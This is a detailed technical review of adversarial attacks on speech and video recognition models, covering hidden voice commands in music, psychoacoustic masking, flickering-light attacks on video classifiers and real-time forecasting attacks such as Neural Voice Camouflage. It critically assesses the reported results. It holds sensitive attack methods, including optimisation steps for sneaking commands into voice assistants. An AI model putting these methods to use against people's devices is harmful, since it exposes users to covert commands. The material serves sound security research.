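*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) was an early over-the-air attack that used no simulated rooms. It hid spoken commands in songs and played the songs to Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. In Kaldi, a neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a hidden Markov model and a search turn the estimates into words. The researchers ran a synthetic recording of the command through Kaldi, noted the most probable state in each frame, and altered the song until the network produced the same sequence. Kaldi recognised all the commands when it received the files directly.

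To make the attack survive playback, Yuan and colleagues first recorded songs through their own loudspeaker and added the difference between the recordings and the original files to the optimisation. This tied the attack to one set of equipment, so they replaced the recorded noise with random noise. They then played two commands through three loudspeakers in a meeting room, recorded them with a phone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60 to 96 per cent, depending on the command and loudspeaker.

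These rates overstate how often Kaldi recognised a whole command, because the paper defines success as the share of the command's words that Kaldi gets right. One command was to call a nine-digit number, and a single wrong digit would have made it useless. The perturbations for playback were also loud, with about 70 per cent as much power as the song. Their signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB, compared with between 14 and 18.6 dB for files fed in directly.

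DeepSpeech was harder to reach, because it has no separate stage whose states an attacker can copy from a spoken command. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, extended Carlini and Wagner's attack in three ways:

1. A filter confined the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well.
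2. They averaged the loss over rooms drawn from 615 recorded impulse responses.
3. They added random noise after the convolution to imitate the noise of the equipment and surroundings.

The researchers hid three short phrases in two four-second music clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song by Owl City. They played each example ten times through a loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone, and ten times over a radio. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios of the quietest perturbations that met each standard with both the loudspeaker and the radio.

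| Music | Phrase | Correct every time | Correct at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

For every phrase, the perturbation could be quieter in the pop song, probably because some of the sung sounds already matched the target. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 dB, the perturbation had almost as much power as the music.

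The 100 per cent success rate is less certain than it looks. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each and reported the quietest version that never failed. A version that works only three times in four on average has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so with 500 versions some could pass by luck. They report no repeat test of the selected versions, and they did all the playback at short range.

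Their comparison of the three techniques gives stronger evidence. Without the impulse responses, the "hello world" attack still worked, but only at −4.2 dB with Bach and −3.8 dB with Owl City. Simulating rooms therefore let them make the perturbation's amplitude about five or six times smaller. Without either the filter or the added noise, none of the attacks worked.

Later attacks worked over greater distances. According to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), one worked at up to 6 metres, even without a direct line between the loudspeaker and the listener. But attacks remain unreliable for whole sentences. Protopopov's 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0 usually failed in real playback, even after succeeding in simulated rooms.

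### Commercial products

Yuan and colleagues also tried some of their songs on two products of iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech recognition company, without access to its models. They played three commands to its voice typing app on phones. The app transcribed "open the door" and "good night" correctly in every test, but never "airplane mode on". The company's transcription service, which received the files directly, also transcribed the first two perfectly and scored 66 per cent for "airplane mode on". The paper counts words, so the service may have got two of the three words right.

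The app also recognised "open the door" from a YouTube video and a radio broadcast, so an attacker might not need to be in the room. The test shows that a perturbation computed on Kaldi can work on a commercial recogniser when played through the air. But the app only typed the words on the screen, so the test doesn't show that a home device would carry out the command. The paper also doesn't give the number of playbacks behind each percentage.

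In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) partly analysed the firmware of an Amazon Echo and concluded that it used Kaldi, but they did not attack an Echo. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) expected the microphone arrays and noise reduction in home devices to weaken their own attack severely. All these findings are from 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence about the devices sold in 2026.

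### How one sound hides another

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on what else they hear. Even in silence, a sound must reach a minimum level to be audible, and this level varies with frequency. Hearing is most sensitive between about 2,000 and 5,000 Hz. A loud sound raises the minimum level for nearby frequencies, an effect called auditory masking. It also hides quieter sounds that come shortly after it and, over a shorter interval, those just before it.

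MP3 compression uses masking to discard sounds that listeners would miss. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where to add sound:

1. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and computes the strength of each frequency.
2. It picks out the peaks that are loud enough to mask their neighbours.
3. It calculates how far each peak raises the minimum audible level at nearby frequencies.
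4. It combines these effects with the minimum level in silence to get a threshold θ(k) for each frequency k in that frame.

A perturbation should be inaudible if its strength p(k) is below the threshold θ(k) at every frequency k. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 50, 30 and 10 dB. A perturbation at 20 dB in all three is audible at the third frequency. One with levels of 45, 25 and 5 dB is inaudible, even though it has about 100 times as much power.

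The thresholds are averages from hearing experiments, and the calculation uses an assumed playback volume. A listener who has better hearing or turns the volume up might hear a perturbation that was calculated to be inaudible.

### Masking in an attack on Kaldi

Schönherr and colleagues applied these thresholds to Kaldi and fed all their recordings into it directly. At every step, they multiplied the gradient for each frame and frequency by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor was large where the perturbation was well below the threshold, and the other was large where the threshold was high. The optimiser therefore made most of its changes where the original sound could hide them. A parameter λ let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels.

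They also used a standard procedure called forced alignment to fit the timing of the target text to the original recording. The next table shows what each part contributed after 500 steps, with λ set to 20 dB where thresholds applied.

| Version of the attack | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Thresholds | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
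| Thresholds and forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The thresholds made the attack much less reliable. Better timing restored some of that reliability and made the noise less audible. With λ at 0, the word error rate for speech rose to 138 per cent, so the attack usually failed within 500 steps.

The paper's headline success rate, up to 98 per cent, comes from a more generous test, in which the attack could run for 5,000 steps on each recording. The best result was for speech with λ at 40 dB. Even with λ at 0, at most 9 out of 100 attempts failed, but some successes took 500 or 1,000 steps, and each step can add noise. The thresholds were not a strict limit even at λ = 0, since the perturbations for speech still exceeded them by about 3 dB on average after 500 steps.

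In a listening test, 22 people typed out what they heard through headphones in a soundproof room. Their word error rate was 12.59 per cent for the original recordings and 12.61 per cent for the altered ones, and nobody understood the hidden text. The perturbation therefore left the speech as intelligible as before, though listeners may still have noticed the change.

In a second test, listeners rated sound quality from 0 to 100, and the analysis included 27 of them. They gave higher ratings to recordings made with thresholds than to those made without, but usually rated the original highest. For one recording of birdsong, however, many listeners rated the altered versions about as highly as the original. Direct comparison is a severe test because a victim would not normally have the original to compare.

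### Exact sentences that most listeners missed

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser with convolutional and LSTM layers in its encoder and an LSTM decoder with attention. The loss is

ℓ = J(x + δ, t) + α · ℓ_θ, with ℓ_θ = the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

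The second term counts only the decibels above the threshold. In the three-frequency example, it is zero for the hidden perturbation and 10/3, or about 3.3, for the other.

Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, because the optimiser could not easily push a large perturbation below the threshold and fool the network at the same time, so Qin and colleagues split the attack into two stages. The first leaves out ℓ_θ and searches for a small perturbation that produces the target, lowering a limit on the largest sample as Carlini and Wagner did. The second removes that limit and adds ℓ_θ. Every 20 steps, the program checks whether the attack succeeds and, if it does, raises α to make the perturbation less audible. Every 50 steps, it checks again and lowers α if the attack fails.

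Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as the exact target sentence when they were fed in directly, but it transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. The targets were about as long as the original sentences, which made the attack easier than forcing a long sentence into a short clip.

The researchers recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed control questions, and asked the other 77 about recordings made with this attack and with Carlini and Wagner's.

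| Question | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged it identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Preferred the original as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, in which the victim hears one recording and has nothing to compare it with. The difference between 19 and 23 per cent was not statistically significant, though a larger study might have detected a small effect. When listeners could compare recordings, they chose the original 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The masked perturbations were therefore hard to notice but not completely inaudible.

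### Combining masking with playback

The masking should survive playback in a room because the room changes the speech and the perturbation in much the same way. Convolution multiplies each frequency of both by the same factor, so a perturbation that was well below the speech at a given frequency stays well below it. Qin and colleagues used this to justify computing the masking thresholds once, on the clean recording. The reasoning is approximate because it requires most of the echo to fall within one frame, which lasted 128 milliseconds in their calculation.

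Fooling the recogniser after playback in a room is harder. Their masked recordings, like those made with Carlini and Wagner's method, never produced the target transcription in simulated rooms. They first optimised the perturbation for average performance across rooms, then raised its amplitude limit and required the target to appear in several randomly chosen rooms at once. Finally, they used the masking loss to reduce the audible part of the perturbation. Training used 1,000 simulated rooms, and testing used 100 new ones.

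Without masking, these perturbations produced the exact sentence in 63 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the loudness limit. With masking, the rate fell to 49.65 per cent. For comparison, Lingvo transcribed 31.37 per cent of unaltered recordings without a mistake in the same rooms. In the final step, 19 per cent of the recordings lost their robustness. If the 49.65 per cent excludes these, the complete procedure succeeded in about 40 per cent of cases.

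Listeners reported noise in 83 per cent of the recordings with masking, all of those without it, and 6 per cent of unaltered recordings. The two properties in the paper's title, imperceptible and robust, therefore belong largely to different perturbations. According to the paper, the robust examples do not yet work fully over the air, so its success rates apply only to simulated rooms.

Szurley and Kolter played masked perturbations to DeepSpeech through a real loudspeaker in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. The test therefore covered the effects of the equipment and the volume, but not those of an ordinary room. When the speech and the perturbation came from separate loudspeakers and a language model corrected the output, three out of four trials had no errors. With a single loudspeaker, errors remained. The paper reports these as error rates of 3 and 4 without explaining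 the unit, so they are hard to compare with other results.

The listening studies suggest how much audibility playback costs, although they asked different questions.

| Attack | Designed for | Listeners who heard noise or anything abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Direct input | 15–28%, depending on the type of music |
| Yuan and colleagues | Playback | 65% on average |
| Yakura and Sakuma | Playback | 32–56%, depending on the example |
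| Qin and colleagues, masked | Direct input | 23% |
| Qin and colleagues, masked | Simulated rooms | 83% |

Neither study that used music reports how many people found the unaltered songs abnormal, so some of these listeners may have been reacting to the music or to their headphones. Yakura and Sakuma had 25 people listen to each example, and one compared the sound to a bad Skype connection.

None of the listeners in the music studies identified the hidden command unaided. When Yakura and Sakuma offered a list of eight phrases, at most two of the 25 listeners chose the right one, and most said they couldn't tell. Listeners may also blame a fuzzy song on the loudspeaker, as about 40 per cent did with the playback versions from Yuan and colleagues. An attack can therefore be audible without revealing its purpose, which helps the attacker but is a weaker result than a perturbation that goes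 unnoticed.

### Flickering light

A room also limits attacks on video, because an attacker with a lamp cannot set individual pixels but can make the whole scene slightly brighter, darker or more coloured. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) therefore adds one colour offset to each frame, shifting every pixel by the same red, green and blue values. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses 270 numbers instead of about 13.5 million.

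Their attack minimises the loss plus two penalties. With δₜ for the offset in frame t and sums over all T frames and three colours, these are

D₁ = (1/3T) Σ δₜ² and D₂ = (1/3T) Σ [(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²].

D₁ penalises large offsets. The first part of D₂ penalises fast changes between consecutive frames, which people see as flicker. The second part penalises sudden changes of direction, such as a single bright flash.

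Suppose an attacker shifts one colour over eight frames, repeated in a loop. A rapid flicker with offsets 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 gives an average square of 4 for the size and 80 for the change. A slow swell with offsets 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4, 2 gives 22 for the size and 8 for the change. An attacker who penalises only size would therefore choose the flicker, and one who penalises only change would choose the swell.

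Pony and colleagues compared two versions of an attack on a clip of somebody juggling. The version that minimised the size of the offsets had an average offset of 2.97 per cent of the brightness range and an average change between frames of 4.84 per cent. The version that minimised the change between frames had an average offset of 7.45 per cent and an average change of 2.20 per cent. They found the second version less noticeable, although its offsets were 2.5 times as large.

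The attack fooled I3D every time when each clip had its own pattern, with an average offset of 1 per cent, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. A universal pattern fooled it on 93 per cent of new clips, but the average offset was 15.5 per cent, or about 40 levels, and the brightness changed by about as much from frame to frame.

Part of that 93 per cent comes from the strength of the flicker. Random flicker that jumped between the darkest and brightest offsets of the universal pattern fooled I3D on 48 per cent of clips. When the researchers limited every offset to 5 per cent of the range, the universal pattern fooled it on only 26.2 per cent and the random flicker on 12.2 per cent. Optimising the pattern roughly doubled the fooling rate at both strengths.

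A lamp also has to work no matter when the model starts a new clip. The researchers therefore shifted the pattern by a random number of frames at each training step, which is expectation over transformations applied to time. This reduced the universal fooling rate to 83.1 per cent.

They then used a colour-changing bulb to light a room in which people performed actions in front of a camera. In one demonstration, they had computed the pattern from an earlier recording of a similar scene, and the model labelled ironing as "drawing". With a universal pattern, it labelled juggling as "skydiving". The model's answer changed after a delay, as its 90-frame window filled with altered frames. The paper shows examples but gives no success rate for these tests, so the 93 and 83.1 per cent apply only to edited files.

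### Do people notice flicker more than fixed noise?

The main objection to this attack is that people notice changes over time more readily than a fixed pattern. A viewer may attribute a video that is 8 levels brighter throughout to the camera's exposure, but brightening only every second frame by that amount makes the whole picture pulse. At 25 frames per second, it pulses 12.5 times per second, well within the range that people can see as flicker. Fine noise that stays the same in every frame does not pulse and can blend into the picture's texture.

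Pony and colleagues partly accept this objection. They penalise fast changes and acknowledge that the universal pattern is visible in the room, but suggest that viewers might mistake it for an ordinary lighting fault or that nobody might be watching. They rely on their own judgement and published examples to assess how noticeable the weaker single-clip patterns are. They did not test viewers, so it is unknown how many people would notice even the 1 per cent version.

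They also argue that changing only a few frames makes an attack more conspicuous, because the pattern looks unnatural. Viewers in the study by Hwang and colleagues did not notice one-frame attacks, which is evidence against that claim. But those perturbations were fine patterns in a single frame, whereas flicker changes the whole picture repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that viewers would miss flicker. Neither study compared the two directly.

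### Does a small norm mean an unnoticed change?

Many papers call a perturbation imperceptible because they limited its norm, but a small norm does not guarantee that listeners will miss a change to audio. In the study by Qin and colleagues, 66 per cent of listeners heard noise in audio made with Carlini and Wagner's method, which keeps the perturbation's largest sample small. Only 23 per cent heard noise in audio made with the masked attack, which did not limit the largest sample in its second stage.

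Szurley and Kolter measured the signal-to-noise ratio and computed an estimate of speech quality for the same 100 recordings. Adding a masking penalty lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much power, but estimated speech quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 out of a maximum of 4.5. No one listened to these recordings, and such estimates can be wrong, but the result agrees with the listening study.

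A 2026 measurement supports this. Prescott and colleagues found that random noise sharply lowered estimated speech quality, though it stayed within the limit that Ziv and colleagues had called perceptually subtle. This score was also computed, so it doesn't directly measure what people hear.

A perturbation with a small enough norm is inaudible because it stays below the hearing threshold at every frequency, but these experiments allowed larger perturbations. Comparing norms is also useful when two perturbations have a similar structure and accompany similar recordings. For example, the songs that Yuan and colleagues prepared for playback had much lower signal-to-noise ratios than those for direct input, and far more listeners found them abnormal. For video, the juggling clip suggests that speed of change matters as much as size, but this rests on the judgement of the researchers who made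 the clip.

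## Attacking frames that have not yet arrived

Carlini and Wagner needed the complete recording and about an hour of computing to make one adversarial example. An attacker targeting a live conversation or camera feed has neither. The attacker can change only frames that have not arrived, and must choose the perturbation before knowing what speech or picture it will combine with.

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between observation and action. If a one-second spoken command is divided into 100 slices of 10 milliseconds, an attacker who acts at the start can change every slice but has heard none of them. Halfway through, the attacker has heard 50 slices and can change the remaining 50, and by the end has heard all 100 but can no longer change any.

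An attacker can either compute a fixed pattern beforehand and play it whatever the input turns out to be, or forecast, using a network that follows the stream and keeps producing a perturbation for the moments just ahead. A fixed pattern can start with the first frame but cannot adapt to the speaker, whereas a forecast adapts but misses the opening frames and has to allow for the time that recording, computing and playback take. Deka and colleagues' step-by-step attack avoids this delay only by assuming that the attacker can read a frame and alter it before the model receives it, which is not possible with a loudspeaker in a room.

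### Why one pattern can fool a model on many inputs

A fixed pattern for live input has to be a universal perturbation, because the attacker computes it without the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single pattern can make an image classifier mislabel most images. Universal versions now exist for single video frames, appended closing titles and flickering light, and one fixed sound can make Whisper transcribe nothing.

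Suppose a model's input has only two numbers, and the attacker can change each by up to ε. For one recording, the loss rises by 3 per unit added to the first number and by 1 per unit added to the second. For another recording, these rates are −1 and 2. If the attacker can perturb each recording separately, (ε, ε) raises the first loss by 4ε and (−ε, ε) raises the second by 3ε. If both recordings must share one perturbation, (ε, ε) raises the total loss most, but it raises the first loss by 4ε and the second by only ε.

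A universal perturbation therefore works better the more the slopes of many inputs point in the same direction. It usually has to be stronger than a perturbation for a single input, as in the flickering-light attack by Pony and colleagues.

### The boundary effect in video

A video model that runs on a live feed cuts the stream into clips and labels each one. The attacker doesn't know where the cuts fall. If the attacker loops a fixed pattern of four frames, A, B, C and D, a model that starts one frame late receives B, C, D and A. An attacker who optimised only the original order has no reason to expect the shifted order to work.

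Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, found that the best perturbation for a frame depends heavily on the frame's position in the clip. They attacked a model that reads 16 frames at a time. The best perturbation for a frame at position 5 had a correlation of only 0.39 with the best one for the same frame at position 9, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no linear relation. They call this the boundary effect, because the best perturbation depends on where the clip begins and ends. The weak frame positions that Hwang and colleagues later found are a related effect.

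To produce the pattern, Li and colleagues train a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a perturbation for a whole clip. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to fool a second network. Here the video model replaces the second network, and its weights stay fixed. The researchers add the generator's output to training clips, compute how the model's predictions change, and use the gradient to adjust the generator.

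One remedy for the boundary effect is to shift the pattern cyclically during training. If the pattern runs in a loop, a model that starts its clip o frames late receives the pattern rotated by o frames. A 16-frame clip has only 16 such rotations, so training can cover them all. A pattern that works under every rotation will work wherever the model starts its clip.

A live attacker also cannot tell in advance when the action they want to hide will occur, so the pattern has to run all the time. If it made the model mislabel everything, the operator of a surveillance camera would soon notice. The training loss therefore has a second term that protects all other actions. With J₁ for the average loss on clips of the target action, J₂ for the average loss on other clips, and δ⁽ᵒ⁾ for the pattern rotated by o frames, the aim is to make

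λ · J₁(δ⁽ᵒ⁾) − J₂(δ⁽ᵒ⁾)

as large as possible on average over the rotations. The constant λ sets how much a missed target action counts against an error on another one.

A simpler variant repeats one perturbation image in every frame. Rotating the order of the frames then changes nothing, so timing no longer matters. The attacker also has only a sixteenth as many numbers to choose, and the pattern doesn't flicker.

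The tests used UCF101 and Jester, a collection of hand-gesture clips. Li and colleagues report that the model mislabelled more than 80 per cent of clips of the target actions, while other actions were largely unaffected. In many cases, the single repeated picture was enough. This is compatible with the boundary effect, because a compromise between the best perturbations for different positions can be strong enough even when those perturbations differ widely, as in the example with two numbers.

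The detailed figures are less dependable. For the cyclic pattern on UCF101, the paper gives the rates for the target action and the other actions in one passage, then swaps them in another. For the Jester gesture "shaking hands", it gives 57.78 per cent two different meanings, so it is unclear how well the attack worked on that gesture.

### A fixed pattern for speech

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) computed a fixed pattern for DeepSpeech, about 9 seconds long, which they cut short or extended with silence to match each recording. They measured its effect by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the original text into the new one, divided by the length of the original. They counted an attack as successful if this rate exceeded 0.5.

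They build the pattern up from one recording to the next:

1. They begin with silence.
2. They add the current pattern to a training recording and check whether the transcript has changed by more than half.
3. If it has not, they use the iterated gradient sign attack to find a small further change that raises the CTC loss enough.
4. They add this change to the pattern and cut back any sample that exceeds the limit.
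5. They go through the recordings again until the pattern works on a large enough share of a separate set.

The training set contained 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, and the test used other recordings. The table gives the results, with loudness converted to peak amplitude. The last column shows the effect of adding the same patterns to recordings for a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network.

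| Mean loudness | Peak, relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Character error rate on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −41.86 dB | 0.8% | 56.13% | 0.64 | – |
| −38.34 dB | 1.2% | 72.49% | 0.82 | 26.97% |
| −35.84 dB | 1.6% | 80.47% | 0.95 | 31.18% |
| −32.32 dB | 2.4% | 89.06% | 1.11 | 42.05% |
| −29.82 dB | 3.2% | 88.24% | 1.07 | 63.28% |

A character error rate above 1 means the number of character changes exceeds the length of the original text. At −32 dB, the pattern is about as loud as the perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, but it only garbles the transcript.

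Random noise within the same limit succeeded much less often. Neekhara and colleagues take this as support for an explanation first proposed for images, that the boundaries between a model's answers run in similar directions near many different inputs. A single pattern aimed across those boundaries can therefore change the model's answer for many inputs, while noise in a random direction rarely crosses a boundary.

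They also report a success rate of 80.47 per cent with 1,000 training recordings. They give the same figure for 5,000 recordings at the same limit, so either the other 4,000 made no difference to the success rate or the paper repeats a number by mistake.

The researchers always started the pattern and the recording at the same time, so they did not test live use, where a person may start speaking at any point in the loop. They also added the pattern directly to the audio files, so the success rates do not reflect the effects of a loudspeaker and a room.

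### Learning to forecast from an offline attacker

Gong and colleagues took the other route. If recording, computing and playback cause a delay of d frames, their perturbation has the form

δₜ = g(x₁, …, xₖ), with k = t − d − 1,

and it is zero as long as k is below 1. The function g is a neural network. With ten frames and a delay of two, the attacker has to leave the first three frames alone. The change to frame 4 can depend only on frame 1, and the change to frame 10 on frames 1 to 7.

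A forecast is possible because the parts of an input depend on one another. For example, inputs might fall into two groups, one where the attacker should push the second value up and one where the attacker should push it down. An attacker who has seen nothing can only guess the direction, but the first value may reveal the group, and therefore the right direction, without the attacker needing to know what the second value will be.

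Gong and colleagues describe the task as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The reward arrives only at the end of the word, after the model answers, so the program cannot easily tell which earlier actions helped. Testing the model on half a word doesn't solve this, because its answers to partial input are unreliable.

The network learns to imitate an offline attacker, called the expert, which receives the complete recording and searches for a good perturbation. Each recording provides many training examples, which pair the audio up to some moment with the perturbation the expert found. The network learns to predict that perturbation from the audio received so far, with a single quick computation instead of a slow search.

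The target was a convolutional network that recognises ten spoken words, such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go", in one-second recordings. It classified 88.7 per cent of validation recordings correctly. The attack was limited to five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long and of fixed loudness, so that the attacking network only had to set their timing.

The expert used differential evolution to search for the best five moments. This method repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The search needed the model's confidence scores but not its weights. The forecasting network, which had three LSTM layers, updated its five predicted times every 0.01 seconds and sent the burst once a predicted time had arrived or passed.

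The live attack changed the model's answer in up to 43.5 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best offline expert. On recordings not used to train either the target model or the attacking network, the maximum was 42.2 per cent. The live attack clearly outperformed noise at random moments, and its success rate was 30 to 50 per cent of the expert's at most loudness levels.

The 43.5 per cent figure comes from bursts at the maximum amplitude the file allows. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is audible even at low amplitude, and compare it to the buzzing of an ordinary loudspeaker. They did not test playback through the air, although the attack is meant to interfere with a person who is speaking.

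The gap seems to come mainly from the network's imperfect imitation of the expert, rather than from the missing future audio. The network's bursts were off from the expert's times by 0.1135 seconds on average, and were still off by 0.1091 seconds when it received the entire recording. The expert is hard to imitate because its search starts from random candidates and can settle on different times for the same recording.

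Lack of time still matters in individual cases. In one recording, the predictions became stable only halfway through the speech, when the attack had already sent three of its five bursts. A small average difference in timing could still have a large effect on the success rate, because a single badly timed burst may decide whether the attack works.

### Neural Voice Camouflage

Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, extended the forecast from a list of ten words to continuous speech. Their convolutional network takes the last 2 seconds of speech and outputs half a second of sound, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. The first 2.5 seconds of speech therefore remain unprotected. The computation takes 0.014 seconds, which leaves the rest of the delay for recording and playback.

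Many different sounds could follow in half a second, and a perturbation made for one might fail on the others, so the network doesn't try to predict the speech itself. During training, the researchers add the network's output to the speech that came next and adjust the network to raise DeepSpeech's CTC loss. Over many recordings, it learns to produce sounds that raise this loss on average across the likely continuations. The result resembles a universal perturbation, but for everything that might follow the last 2 seconds instead of for all speech. This method also doesn't need the offline expert that Gong and colleagues had to imitate.

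The perturbation peaks at 0.8 per cent of the speech's amplitude, or about −42 dB. The researchers compare it to a quiet air conditioner. The table gives word error rates (in per cent) on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

| Interference | Peak, relative to the speech | DeepSpeech | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Random noise | 0.8% | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| Random noise | 10% | 47.1 | 70.3 |
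| Gradient attack on past speech, applied to later speech | 0.8% | 20.5 | 44.4 |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 0.8% | 80.2 | 28.0 |
| Gradient attack with the full recording | 0.8% | 100.9 | 94.5 |

On DeepSpeech, the forecasting attack performs much more like the offline attack than the live gradient attack. The comparison also favors the live gradient attack unfairly, since it needs more than 3 seconds to compute a perturbation for 2 seconds of speech and could not keep up with a real speaker. Its poor result shows how quickly an ordinary adversarial perturbation goes out of date.

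The comparison on wav2vec 2.0 is different because the researchers trained the camouflage on DeepSpeech and did not adapt it to this model, while the gradient attacks used wav2vec 2.0's own gradients. The camouflage's 28.0 per cent is far above the effect of equally loud random noise but below that of the live gradient attack.

To test how closely the perturbation is tailored to the speech, Chiquier and colleagues played the perturbation made for one recording over another. The word error rate on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2 to 35.0 per cent, so the forecast does adapt to the speech it has heard. But the swapped perturbation still added 23.7 percentage points to the clean error rate of 11.3 per cent, about a third of the original increase, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the particular speech. A perturbation designed to work on all speech might do better than a swapped one, but the paper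 does not test this.

An imprecise start also weakens the attack without stopping it. When the researchers trained a network for immediate playback and then played its output later, the error rate fell moderately, but by more than the attack's shorter duration could explain.

Correcting DeepSpeech's output with a language model raised the word error rate to 87.6 per cent. The model split invented words into several real ones, which added to the errors. Noise-removal software lowered the rate to 47.0 per cent. Training DeepSpeech on attacked speech lowered it to 52.5 per cent, but also raised the error rate on clean speech to 18.7 per cent.

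To test this in real rooms, the researchers played the camouflage through loudspeakers while a person spoke, and recorded both with another device. The paper shows examples of garbled transcripts but gives no error rate for this test, so the 80.2 per cent applies only to sound mixed digitally.

### Adding a guess at the coming words

A listener who hears "please turn off the" can guess what kind of word comes next. The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken*, called Semantic Gambit, uses a language model to make such guesses. It proceeds in four steps:

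1. The attacker records the first 1 to 4 seconds of an utterance.
2. The target recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, transcribes them.
3. Llama 3 8B, a language model, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens, about as many as 3 seconds of speech contain.
4. A generator combines the recorded sound, the transcript and the guess, and produces a 3-second perturbation.

The text is also useful in a live attack. Once the perturbation starts to play, the attacker's microphone picks it up, which makes the speaker harder to hear. This interference doesn't affect the transcript or the guess, because both come from the clean sound before the attack.

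All perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, so their average amplitude was a tenth of the speech's. The strongest attack raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from about 2 per cent to 35.6 per cent. A rebuilt version of Neural Voice Camouflage raised it to 12.2 per cent under the same conditions. The 35.6 per cent figure is a best case, which assumes that the perturbation starts immediately after the first second of speech.

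The 35.6 per cent average weights each utterance by its length. If every utterance counts equally, the average rises to 49.6 per cent, because a 3-second burst covers a larger part of a short utterance. The median error rate was 93.3 per cent for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2 per cent for longer ones. The experiment tested only one 3-second burst per utterance, a limit that a continuous attack would not have.

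### Forecast and fixed pattern on the same model

*Hearing the Unspoken* also tests a fixed pattern against wav2vec 2.0, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The table shows the paper's word error rates, in per cent, averaged over recorded openings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. "Sound only" means the same generator without any text.

| Delay before the perturbation | With language model | Sound only | Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt | Fixed pattern | Offline gradient attack |
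|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| 1 second | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 |

The attack with the language model beat the fixed pattern, and the fixed pattern beat the rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage, in each of the 12 combinations of opening and delay. An attack based on a forecast can therefore do worse than a pattern that ignores the speaker.

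The language model's advantage depends on the delay. The whole procedure took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds on a fast graphics processor, almost all of it for the language model, so the attack could not have met a delay of zero or half a second with this equipment. Only the last row was achievable, and there the language-model attack leads the fixed pattern by less than 5 percentage points and the sound-only version by less than 3. A faster language model could recover some of the advantage lost to the delay.

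Even the last row may overstate the attack's advantage, since the other methods don't need a one-second delay. The generator alone takes about 3 milliseconds, and a fixed pattern needs no computation. If each method gets roughly the delay it needs, the figures are 17.0 per cent with the language model, 15.6 for sound only and 13.8 for the fixed pattern. This comparison is approximate because the delay also affects which utterances are long enough for the test.

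Differences of this size may partly reflect chance. The researchers trained with a single random seed, and the results jump between neighbouring settings. With a 1-second opening and a half-second delay, for example, the sound-only version did better than the one with the language model (19.6 against 16.3 per cent). Other versions of the generator showed similar jumps.

The result for Neural Voice Camouflage is also hard to interpret. The original produced half a second of sound at a time from 2 seconds of speech, and its designers tuned it on DeepSpeech. The rebuilt version had to attack a different recogniser over a 3-second window. In one setting, it raised the error rate only from 2.02 to 2.16 per cent, so the training may have failed there.

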